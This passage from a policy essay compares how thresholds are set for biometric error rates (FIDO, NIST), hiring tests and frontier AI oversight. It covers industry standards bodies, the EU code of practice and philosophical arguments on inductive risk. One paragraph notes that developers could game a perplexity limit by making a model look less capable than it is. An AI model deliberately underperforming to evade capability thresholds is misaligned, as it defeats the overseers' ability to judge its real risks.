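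Version 2.0 did add a note, relevant to all these figures, that FIDO expects vendors to aim for much better results than the limit requires, because test results vary and a product close to the limit could fail by chance. There is some evidence that vendors do this. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* describes a Taiwanese fingerprint reader that let through fewer than 1% of spoofing attacks against a limit of 7%. But the same reader rejected genuine users 3.6% of the time, which was comfortably under the 7% limit but would have failed the 3% limit of 2019. FIDO also doesn't explain in the note why any limit should be 7% and not 2%. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the commercial laboratory allows only 1% of attacks to succeed in a more demanding spoofing test of its own, though its mix of attacks is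 different.

FIDO changed its limits three times in 19 months, which supports the claim about speed, since few legislatures could move that fast. But two of those three changes made a certificate easier to get, so a committee can also use its speed to loosen a rule. FIDO could fairly answer that it kept the stricter levels, and that a bank can look up which level a product reached and refuse products certified only at the weaker levels.

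### Limits that follow the size of the test

The reasons FIDO does record are statistical. If a test produces no errors in N comparisons, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/N. FIDO asks for 245 volunteers because they form 29,890 pairs, and 3 divided by 29,890 is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

In the face-verification programme it added in 2024, FIDO seems to have worked in the other direction, from the number of people tested to the limit. At the higher level, laboratories test 100 people and the false accept limit is 1 in 3,000. A note explains the figure by the number of people and a variant of the same rule. The arithmetic also fits the 1-in-100 limit, since 25 people form 300 pairs and 3 divided by 300 is 1%. Tests on 25 people are presumably cheaper than tests on 245, which is a good reason to offer them but is unrelated to how much harm a false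 accept does.

For these smaller tests, a vendor seeking Level 1 or 2 must also submit its own data showing a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows FIDO's rules and is consistent with the laboratory's own results, but under the 2024 policy it is not meant to analyse the data in depth. A test on 25 people could expose a large exaggeration but not a moderate one. So for its most basic certificates, FIDO leaves part of the testing to the developer.

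Even experts can write inconsistent thresholds. In version 4.1, the summary table applies the 1-in-10,000 laboratory limit to Levels 1+ and 2+, while a later paragraph applies it to Levels 2 and 2+. For a vendor seeking Level 2, the paragraph's limit is a hundred times stricter than the table's. The laboratory judged Elan's Level 2 reader against 1 in 100, so practice seems to follow the table.

FIDO also has little power over anyone who ignores it. A phone maker can sell an uncertified fingerprint reader, and FIDO requires certified biometrics only in devices that seek Level 3 or above in a separate security programme. Its main sanction is to withdraw a certificate. Under a 2021 policy, FIDO removes a suspended product from its public list but doesn't announce the suspension. The certificates have value because customers want them, and FIDO's numbers have gained some official standing since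 NIST adopted a matching limit.

### An optional test for demographic differences

Version 4.0 (April 2024) introduced a test for differential performance, which was still optional in version 4.1 (January 2025). A system passes if its false reject rate is below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. Vendors can take the differential performance test only if their systems undergo the larger test on 245 people.

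FIDO explains this limit better than any of the others. Each group may contain only about 50 people, so one group can look worse than another by chance. FIDO ran simulations and chose 6% to keep the probability of wrongly singling out a group below 5%. The 6% limit therefore protects vendors from false alarms, but FIDO does not give a figure for how often the test would miss a real difference.

The larger problem is that FIDO's test covers only false rejects, although false positives varied far more between groups than false negatives did in NIST's 2019 results for face recognition. Measuring false accepts would take many more volunteers, because 50 people form only 1,225 pairs, which can show a false accept rate no lower than about 1 in 400. A face system could falsely reject members of every group equally often, pass the optional test, and still be far easier for impostors to fool when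 the victim belongs to a particular group.

### A standards body for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan. AI companies would fund the body, which would vet their most capable models before release. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous. Hassabis argued that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away and that the world wasn't ready.

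His model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body funded by the industry. It writes rules for brokers, examines their firms, and can fine or expel them.

FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can overturn FINRA's penalties. Federal law also requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so a broker can't avoid a rule just by resigning.

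Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took up the idea. They were already in talks when Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to Hassabis's proposal.

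Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the group's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Stan writes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Some of the resistance came from other technology companies. Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea.

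A fuller account of the planned functions comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The authority would

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

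The authority would also develop the benchmarks used to determine which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. The working group had not agreed whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, and some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

As of 28 September, the date of Stan's article, nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Membership was also undecided. The working group was considering well-known figures for the leading posts but had not yet approached all of them.

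### Objections to the planned authority, and replies

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised letting AI companies police themselves. FIDO's experience suggests that a voluntary body can work when customers have their own reasons to care about the standard. A bank that loses money to fraud, for example, will want phones with good fingerprint readers. An AI company's customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers from a biological weapon, so a certificate alone would put less pressure on the company.

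The companies can reply that they asked for an overseer and didn't get one. 李 reports that the White House told the three to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. On this view, the choice in late 2026 was between an industry body and nothing, and the government could adopt the body's standards later. This is a reasonable argument for starting, but it doesn't cover the case where the government never adopts them. FINRA's predecessor, by contrast, registered with the SEC in 1939 under a law Congress had passed the year before, so the legal powers existed before the body did.

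Other critics fear that the authority would be too strong. Some people in the industry worry that the large companies could use its standards to keep out competitors, particularly developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Meta and many of those developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The three founders' choice of benchmarks would then have determined when their rivals had to be tested.

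The lack of an overseer could also create an antitrust problem. Competitors that agree to limit what they sell risk breaking antitrust law, and a coordinated slowdown would be roughly that kind of agreement. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. An AI standards body that no agency supervised would probably find it harder to use that defence. The coordinated slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal, may therefore depend on the oversight that the companies have had to drop.

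Others accept the FINRA model but think the details will decide whether it works. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* made this case in July. Tabassi, one of its three authors, had helped edit FIDO's requirements while at NIST.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Frontier developers would also have to agree on what to measure before they could agree on a threshold, and a poor metric would weaken even a strict threshold. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, shows how hard it is to choose a metric.

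Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability that it gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives the right word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

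The measure is attractive to a standards body because it produces a single number and takes little compute. It can also keep showing improvement, whereas a benchmark can't once models answer every question correctly. People can guess the next word too, so a standards body can compare models with humans.

But a developer could easily game a limit on perplexity. It would want its model to look less capable than it is, and making a model worse at predicting text is much easier than making it better.

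Perplexity also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks such as fixing a program without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could still use it to make its model more capable. A standards body could use perplexity as one measure among several, but then somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

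### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committees

In Europe, industry experts already help to write AI standards that have legal effect. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". It leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a standard officially recognised by the European Commission is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, does most of the drafting.

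National standards bodies send experts to the committee, and many of them work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Companies have much of the relevant knowledge, and they can afford to pay staff to attend years of meetings, which a consumer group with two employees usually can't do.

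EU law requires balance only in general terms. The AI Act requires participants in standard-setting to seek balanced representation of interests, and the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires the standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small businesses, consumers, and environmental and social groups. Neither law sets a maximum share for industry. The EU helps fund organisations that represent these groups, and those organisations can attend and comment, but the national bodies hold the votes.

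The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, usually considers a committee that votes on safety standards balanced if no single interest category makes up more than a third of it. JTC 21 would fail that test if companies and consultancies counted as one interest, and so would an authority on which only frontier developers had a vote.

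## The view that government should set them

The main reason for wanting a public authority to set thresholds is that companies can't opt out of the law, whereas they can decline to join an industry body whose threshold they dislike. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but the AI Act, which the code is meant to help companies follow, still applies to Meta's models.

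Supporters also argue that government has more legitimacy to set thresholds. Somebody has to decide how many customers may be locked out to stop one impostor, and in a democracy people usually leave such decisions to representatives they can vote out. People can also take a public authority to court and make it give its reasons. The public has no vote on the FIDO Alliance's board, and FIDO recorded no reason for several of the changes to its limits.

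Opponents reply that governments are slow, know less than developers, and may rewrite a rule because of an election. The US government's identity guidelines are a good test of these claims, since NIST has published its drafts and the comments on them.

### How one in 10,000 became a federal limit

People who apply online for a tax account or unemployment benefits have to prove who they are. NIST's digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63) set out how the agency, or the company it hires, should check. White House policy directs federal agencies to follow them. State agencies consult them too, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaigning group, and the ACLU noted in comments on the first draft (EPIC and ACLU, 2023). But even this public threshold doesn't bind companies that don't work for the government.

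The 2017 edition of NIST's guidance allowed biometric login systems a false match rate of up to 1 in 1,000. The latest revision tightened this to 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the change reflected better technology and brought NIST closer to other standards, including FIDO's. NIST also introduced biometric limits for identity proofing, the first check on a new applicant, with a maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a maximum false non-match rate of 1 in 100.

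Both reasons are sensible, since a limit that every product easily beats achieves nothing, and a vendor can use much the same testing for FIDO and for the federal market. But neither reason concerns the harm that a false match does to a victim of identity theft. NIST gave official force to a figure that a committee that included vendors had already chosen.

EPIC and ACLU called the two proofing limits "lopsided benchmarks" that put security ahead of access. The limit on rejecting genuine applicants is indeed a hundred times looser than the limit on accepting impostors. If a million people applied for a benefit and 1% of them were impostors, a system exactly at both limits would wrongly reject 9,900 genuine applicants and let in one impostor. In practice, more impostors would get in, because they use fakes and choose victims who look like them, and a rejected applicant may have another way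 to prove their identity.

The revision took almost four years, according to NIST, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. *NIST publishes second draft of digital identity guidelines, invites comment* (Kennedy, 2024) reports that almost 4,000 of those comments came from 140 organisations and individuals in response to the first draft. The old limit of 1 in 1,000 stood for eight years, whereas FIDO once changed its limits three times in 19 months. The slow process did let outsiders read each draft and object to it.

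### What vendors, agencies and campaigners asked for

The second draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) required "similar performance" across demographic groups but did not define "similar". The General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared sign-in service, warned that a system could meet the overall limits while doing worse for marginalised groups, and asked NIST to combine the limits with the demographic rule. EPIC and ACLU had asked for results broken down by group. In 2023, Sarah Villarmarzo of the technology firm Easy Dynamics had asked how many percentage points apart two groups may be.

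Villarmarzo also asked whether NIST should set a standard that would push the market forward or one that the market could already meet, and admitted to having no answer. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, suggested requiring results within 20% of the leading performer's, from a test no more than three years old. Such a threshold would tighten as products improved, without another four-year revision. But one vendor's breakthrough could immediately disqualify its competitors, and the threshold would be too lenient if even the best product performed poorly.

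Vendors objected most to the burden of testing. NIST's second draft required an independent retest each time an algorithm changed. The vendor iProov replied that the best algorithms change three or four times a week and that a laboratory test takes about 30 days. It proposed compulsory internal tests after each update, with outside experts auditing the procedures. NIST's final text requires periodic independent tests but only recommends internal ones, so its rule on updates is lighter than the one iProov proposed.

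iProov also wanted human examiners to meet the same error limits as software. It cited a study in which passport officers accepted a photo of a different person in 15% of trials, or 1,500 times as often as NIST allows software to do so. The two figures come from different kinds of test, and iProov has an obvious commercial interest. But it has a point, because applicants whom the software rejects may end up in front of a human examiner. NIST requires training and yearly assessment for these examiners and sets no error limit for them.

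ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, thanked NIST for setting minimum limits and wanted NIST to do the independent testing. It also asked that test results for document-checking software go to agencies and experts, because the public might misread them. NIST refused and kept the duty to publish the results.

Government agencies contributed some of the best technical criticism. The Social Security Administration objected to the "pass rate" that many teams try to maximise, because a team can get a perfect score by removing all security. It recommended measuring how many legitimate users pass and how many bad actors fail.

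*Comments of ACLU & EPIC* (2024) asks NIST to require consultation with affected communities and an in-person route for people who can't use the technology. It warns that "less concrete goals will tend to be sidelined" when they compete with measurable ones, and asks for equity targets as specific as the security targets.

### The final text and the word "equity"

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a numerical limit on differential performance, requiring that no group's error rates be more than 25% worse than those of the overall population.

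| Requirement for identity proofing | Draft, August 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups in one-to-one checks | "Similar performance", with no number | At most 25% worse than the overall rate |
| Groups to consider | Age, race, sex and others | Sex, age and skin tone, where they affect performance |
| False positives when searching a whole database | 1 in 1,000 for each group | 1 in 1,000, with no separate limit for groups |
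| Successful spoofing attacks in remote checks | Below 15% | Below 7% |
| Publication of biometric test results | Required | Required, but a summary may be enough |
| Wider assessment of the service | Equity assessment, open to the public | Customer experience assessment, with a summary for client agencies |

NIST's two limits on spoofing match those for FIDO's Levels 1 and 2, so NIST moved from FIDO's laxer limit to the stricter one.

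Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* reports that the word "equity" appeared more than 30 times in the first two drafts and not at all in the final text. The Trump administration had set out to remove diversity and equity programmes from the federal government. NIST also dropped a requirement that agencies consult their diversity officials. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, explained the new "customer experience" language by saying that a technology fails if people can't use it, however secure it is.

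This is an example of accountability to voters. Americans elected a president who opposed such programmes, and a federal agency changed its document. But the comment period had closed in October 2024, a month before the election, and NIST did not publish a third draft, so outsiders had no formal chance to object to the change.

Removing the word damaged the substance less than one might expect. The demographic rule for one-to-one checks became stricter, but NIST lost the broader assessments that had no number attached, much as ACLU and EPIC had feared. Equal accuracy also had support in both parties. Biometric Update's *Pats on the back, questions and suggestions for NIST’s Digital Identity Guidelines* describes a letter in which three Republican House committee leaders asked NIST how it promoted accurate face recognition across demographics. It also reports that the Center for Democracy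 & Technology wanted performance tests to cover disability and gender identity, neither of which is on NIST's list.

### What 25% allows

If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group may have a rate above 0.75%. The match threshold has to be the same for everyone, so a vendor can't comply by adjusting it for each group.

NIST compares each group with the overall population, not with the best-served group, so two groups can differ by more than 25%. Suppose men and women each make up half the users, and the false non-match rate is 0.6% for men and 1.0% for women. The overall rate is 0.8%, and the rate for women is exactly 25% higher than that. The system passes, even though the rate for women is two-thirds higher than the rate for men.

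Even so, the rule is demanding for false matches, because groups often differed by far more than it allows in NIST's 2019 tests. Checking compliance is also hard. In a million comparisons, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 makes about 100 errors, and it would make about 125 for a group at the 25% limit. Chance can easily move a count of 100 up or down by 10, so a tester needs roughly a million comparisons to tell the two rates apart. Making that many pairs takes about 1,400 people from a single group. NIST has large enough photo collections, but a laboratory that recruits 245 volunteers has too few people.

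NIST's biometric requirements don't specify how certain a tester has to be that a product meets the false match limit. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group that writes guidance on testing biometric products, had proposed adding the words "with adequate confidence level" to that limit. Much now depends on private certifiers. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative has turned the guidelines into criteria for its own certification programme.

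### The four-fifths rule for hiring tests

At NIST's limit, a group's error rate is 1.25 times the overall rate, so the overall rate is 80% of the group's. American employment law has used an 80% threshold since the 1970s, although NIST doesn't cite it as a precedent.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The burden then shifts to the employer, which may keep the test if it can show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.

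The 80% rule comes from California, where the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled 32 professionals into an advisory committee on testing in 1971. The state published guidelines containing the rule in October 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

Dan Biddle, a consultant on employment tests, gives the best-known account of the choice in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005). Some members of the committee wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Many would also have preferred a test of statistical significance, but the officials applying the rule in the field needed something simpler. The committee and its guidelines are well documented. The account of the compromise appears to rest on what participants remembered decades later, so it is plausible but not firmly established. The federal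 agencies described the 80% threshold as a practical way of directing their attention to serious discrepancies, and never presented it as a measurement of harm.

A simple ratio ignores sample size, so an employer that hired 12 of 20 male applicants and nine of 20 female applicants could fail by chance. It can also miss a disparity when almost everyone passes. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), black police officers challenged a hair drug test. Nearly all officers of both races passed, so the ratio was far above 80%, but black officers failed significantly more often. A federal appeals court accepted the statistical evidence and let their claim continue.

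Whether a face recognition system passes can depend on the metric. A passport gate that admits 99% of one group and 80% of another satisfies the four-fifths rule, because 80 divided by 99 is about 0.81, yet it wrongly rejects the second group 20 times as often. NIST's rule applies a similar ratio to errors instead of acceptances, so the gate would fail it badly.

The four-fifths rule has less legal force than its fame suggests. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices called it no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Congress wrote liability for adverse impact into civil rights law in 1991 but left out the 80% figure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority. An employer that fails the rule therefore has less to fear from the government, but workers can still sue under the statute and could win.

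### Europe lets developers draft and officials review

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, but the EU has not set a level of dangerous capability that frontier models must stay below. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a way to comply.

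A developer that signs the safety chapter of the code must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines its own risk tiers, usually by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the developer's models have reached. The developer also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and what safety margin it leaves. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

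The developer therefore proposes the threshold, and a public authority judges whether the proposal is good enough. Unlike Californian officials, the Commission can conclude that a developer with lax tiers has breached its legal duty to reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But without a common minimum, the AI Office has to argue with each company separately about what is acceptable, and the company knows its model best.

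The companies also helped shape the code. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and almost 1,000 people took part, including academics and campaigners. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts in charge. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies far more influence than civil society had.

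The Commission had good reason to consult developers closely, since nobody else could tell it which tests were workable. But outsiders can't easily check what the companies did with their access. Anyone can compare iProov's written comment on retesting with NIST's final text to see how far NIST adopted the vendor's position, while workshop conversations usually leave no comparable record.

### The American government acts without a published threshold

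In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government would get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

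Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November officials still would not disclose how the framework worked.

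The withdrawal shows that a government can move fast, and that it can compel an unwilling company, which no industry body could have done. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed threshold for cyberattacks could reveal what officials know about weaknesses in American systems.

But the other arguments for public authority depend on openness. Voters can't judge whether a secret threshold is too strict or too lax. Other developers can't prepare, because they don't know which test results would bring the same treatment. Officials could also favour one company over another without anyone noticing. A court challenge would be difficult, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies. NIST took years to settle a limit on false matches, but vendors that fail it can look it up.

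### Amodei's plan and the leaked bill

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would give the federal government clearer legal authority over frontier AI. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

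A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill, as The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

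The most important threshold in the leaked bill is the standard of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because it could not rule out a critical level of danger. Under the bill, officials would have had to prove that the danger was real and imminent, using evidence held largely by the developer. A model that could help someone build a weapon might not meet that test until somebody was about to use it. But a hearing before a judge would protect companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Anthropic had an understandable reason to want that protection, and the public has an interest in it too.

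David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators cost a start-up proportionately more than they cost Anthropic. But the waiting period would fall hardest on companies with the strongest models and give their competitors time to catch up. How much smaller firms would suffer depends largely on which models the law covers.

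The safety advocates' complaint about the October bill was almost the opposite of Sacks's. They feared that a company was helping to write a rule too weak to constrain it. Anthropic's proposals could contain some of both kinds of capture, with a standard of proof that rarely binds the leading developers and paperwork that burdens everyone else. Congress could reduce the first risk by making developers show that a model is safe enough, and the second by exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier. Both changes would require Congress to decide what counts as safe enough, or to name an agency that would.

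## The view that testers should publish error rates and leave the threshold to others

NIST limits error rates in its identity guidelines, but in its face recognition evaluations it only measures them and publishes the results. Some people think testers should always do only that and let each user of a system decide what is good enough. A laboratory can establish that a product wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000, but it knows no more than anyone else about whether a casino or a prison should accept that error rate.

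A tester that sets no pass threshold also has less reason to skew its results. Suppose a product may make at most 30 false matches in 300,000 comparisons, and it makes 31. If the laboratory decides that one of the 31 was really two photos of the same person filed under different names, the product passes and the vendor keeps its contract, so the vendor will argue hard for that decision. If the laboratory only publishes error rates, the same decision changes the product's rate from 1.03 to 1.00 in 10,000, and hardly anyone will notice. Vendors still apply some pressure because they like to top a published ranking, but no single pair of photos decides whether they can sell.

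This view assumes that a tester can measure without judging. Philosophers of science debated this assumption in the 1950s, and their arguments apply quite directly to biometric tests.

### Rudner's case that scientists have to judge

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued in four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
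3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary moral sense.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of doing science. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. A sensible inspector demands stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, but no amount of data about either product can determine how much stronger that evidence should be.

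Others had made easier arguments for the same conclusion, such as that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they have biases like everyone else. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a critic can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts and that a good scientist tries to suppress bias. He argued instead that the value judgement is part of the inference itself, so scientists can't remove it by being more careful.

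FIDO's certification test illustrates the argument. A product that makes 20 false accepts in the full test passes at the 80% confidence FIDO chose, but would fail at 95%. Whether the product is acceptable depends on how sure FIDO wants to be, and FIDO can sensibly decide that only by considering what happens to phone owners if it is wrong.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first step. He imagined a scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so the scientist can't "accept" the batch for both. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because the veterinarian would then have to throw away vaccine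 that was good enough for the monkey.

Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and never accept or reject one. The physician and the veterinarian can then weigh the consequences for themselves.

This is very close to what NIST does. With a published error curve, a phone maker and a prison can each apply the rule for choosing a match threshold with their own weights for each kind of error. The argument arguably suits biometrics better than physics. Jeffrey admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities, but biometric testers routinely publish error rates.

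Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. He considered the objection one of the strongest against his account and granted that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but said they wouldn't save Rudner's.

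The objection doesn't seem very damaging when applied to sampling error, because a tester can publish the number of errors and the number of comparisons and let readers choose their own confidence level. But someone has to decide what counts as an error before the errors can be counted.

### Douglas's rat livers

Douglas (2000) took up those earlier decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats various doses for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists had such trouble agreeing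 that they took a majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Regulators relied heavily on this study, so both consequences were foreseeable. Blinding the pathologists to the doses would normally help, but they could tell which rats had received the higher doses from other liver damage on the slides.

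Douglas used this against Jeffrey's division of labour. The officials who set the dioxin limit saw only a count of tumours, not the borderline decisions behind it, so they couldn't weigh the consequences of those decisions. Either the pathologists weighed those consequences or nobody did. She added that values have no direct role in deciding what is true, and bear only on how much risk of error to accept and in which direction.

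Biometric testers face similar decisions. *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of slides by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, explains why software sometimes gives a very high score to photos of two supposedly different people. They may be twins or siblings, or a clerk may have recorded one person under two identities. If testers discard too many of these pairs, the software looks safer than it is, but if they keep them all, they count clerical errors against the software. Testers also have to judge which groups to compare, because an average for "Asian" faces can hide a difference between Indian and Chinese ones.

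In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defended a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answered a recent critic by arguing that formal methods can't resolve the trade-offs in scientific inquiry.

Testers probably can't avoid value judgements entirely, but that doesn't mean they should also set the pass threshold. A laboratory that publishes its rules for doubtful pairs and applies them equally to every vendor has made a judgement that outsiders can inspect and dispute. If it also decides which products may go on sale, it makes a second, much larger judgement, for which it has no special training.

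### How NIST tests face recognition

A vendor that wants its algorithm tested sends the software to NIST, which charges nothing and doesn't require the vendor to reveal how it works. NIST runs the software on photographs that vendors can't see, so they can't tune it to do well on those photos alone.

NIST then publishes the error rates. On one of Grother's slides, the match threshold is "set by system owner to implement a policy". Another slide lists the benchmarks' purposes and puts an exclamation mark before "Certification" and "Procurement", apparently to mean "not", as it does in programming.

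In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published NIST's best-known results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Besides the large differences between regions of birth, they found more false positives for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. In the US mugshots, false positives were most common among American Indians. But a few highly accurate algorithms for searching whole databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

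Accuracy has improved a lot since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best algorithm in March 2026 failed to match about one in 500 pairs of mugshots of the same person when set to allow one false match in a million.

The differences between groups have been harder to reduce. NIST last updated its summary table of them in March 2025. The Federation calculates from that round of results that, on average, the ten best algorithms falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, and women 4.6 times as often as men. The best algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65.

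These ratios are uncertain. NIST has fewer photos of such narrow groups, so the estimates are noisy. Clerks in some countries may also mislabel more photos than clerks in others, and those errors would look like false matches. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the Federation that his company sees a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but operational photos do differ from NIST's.

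### What publication changed

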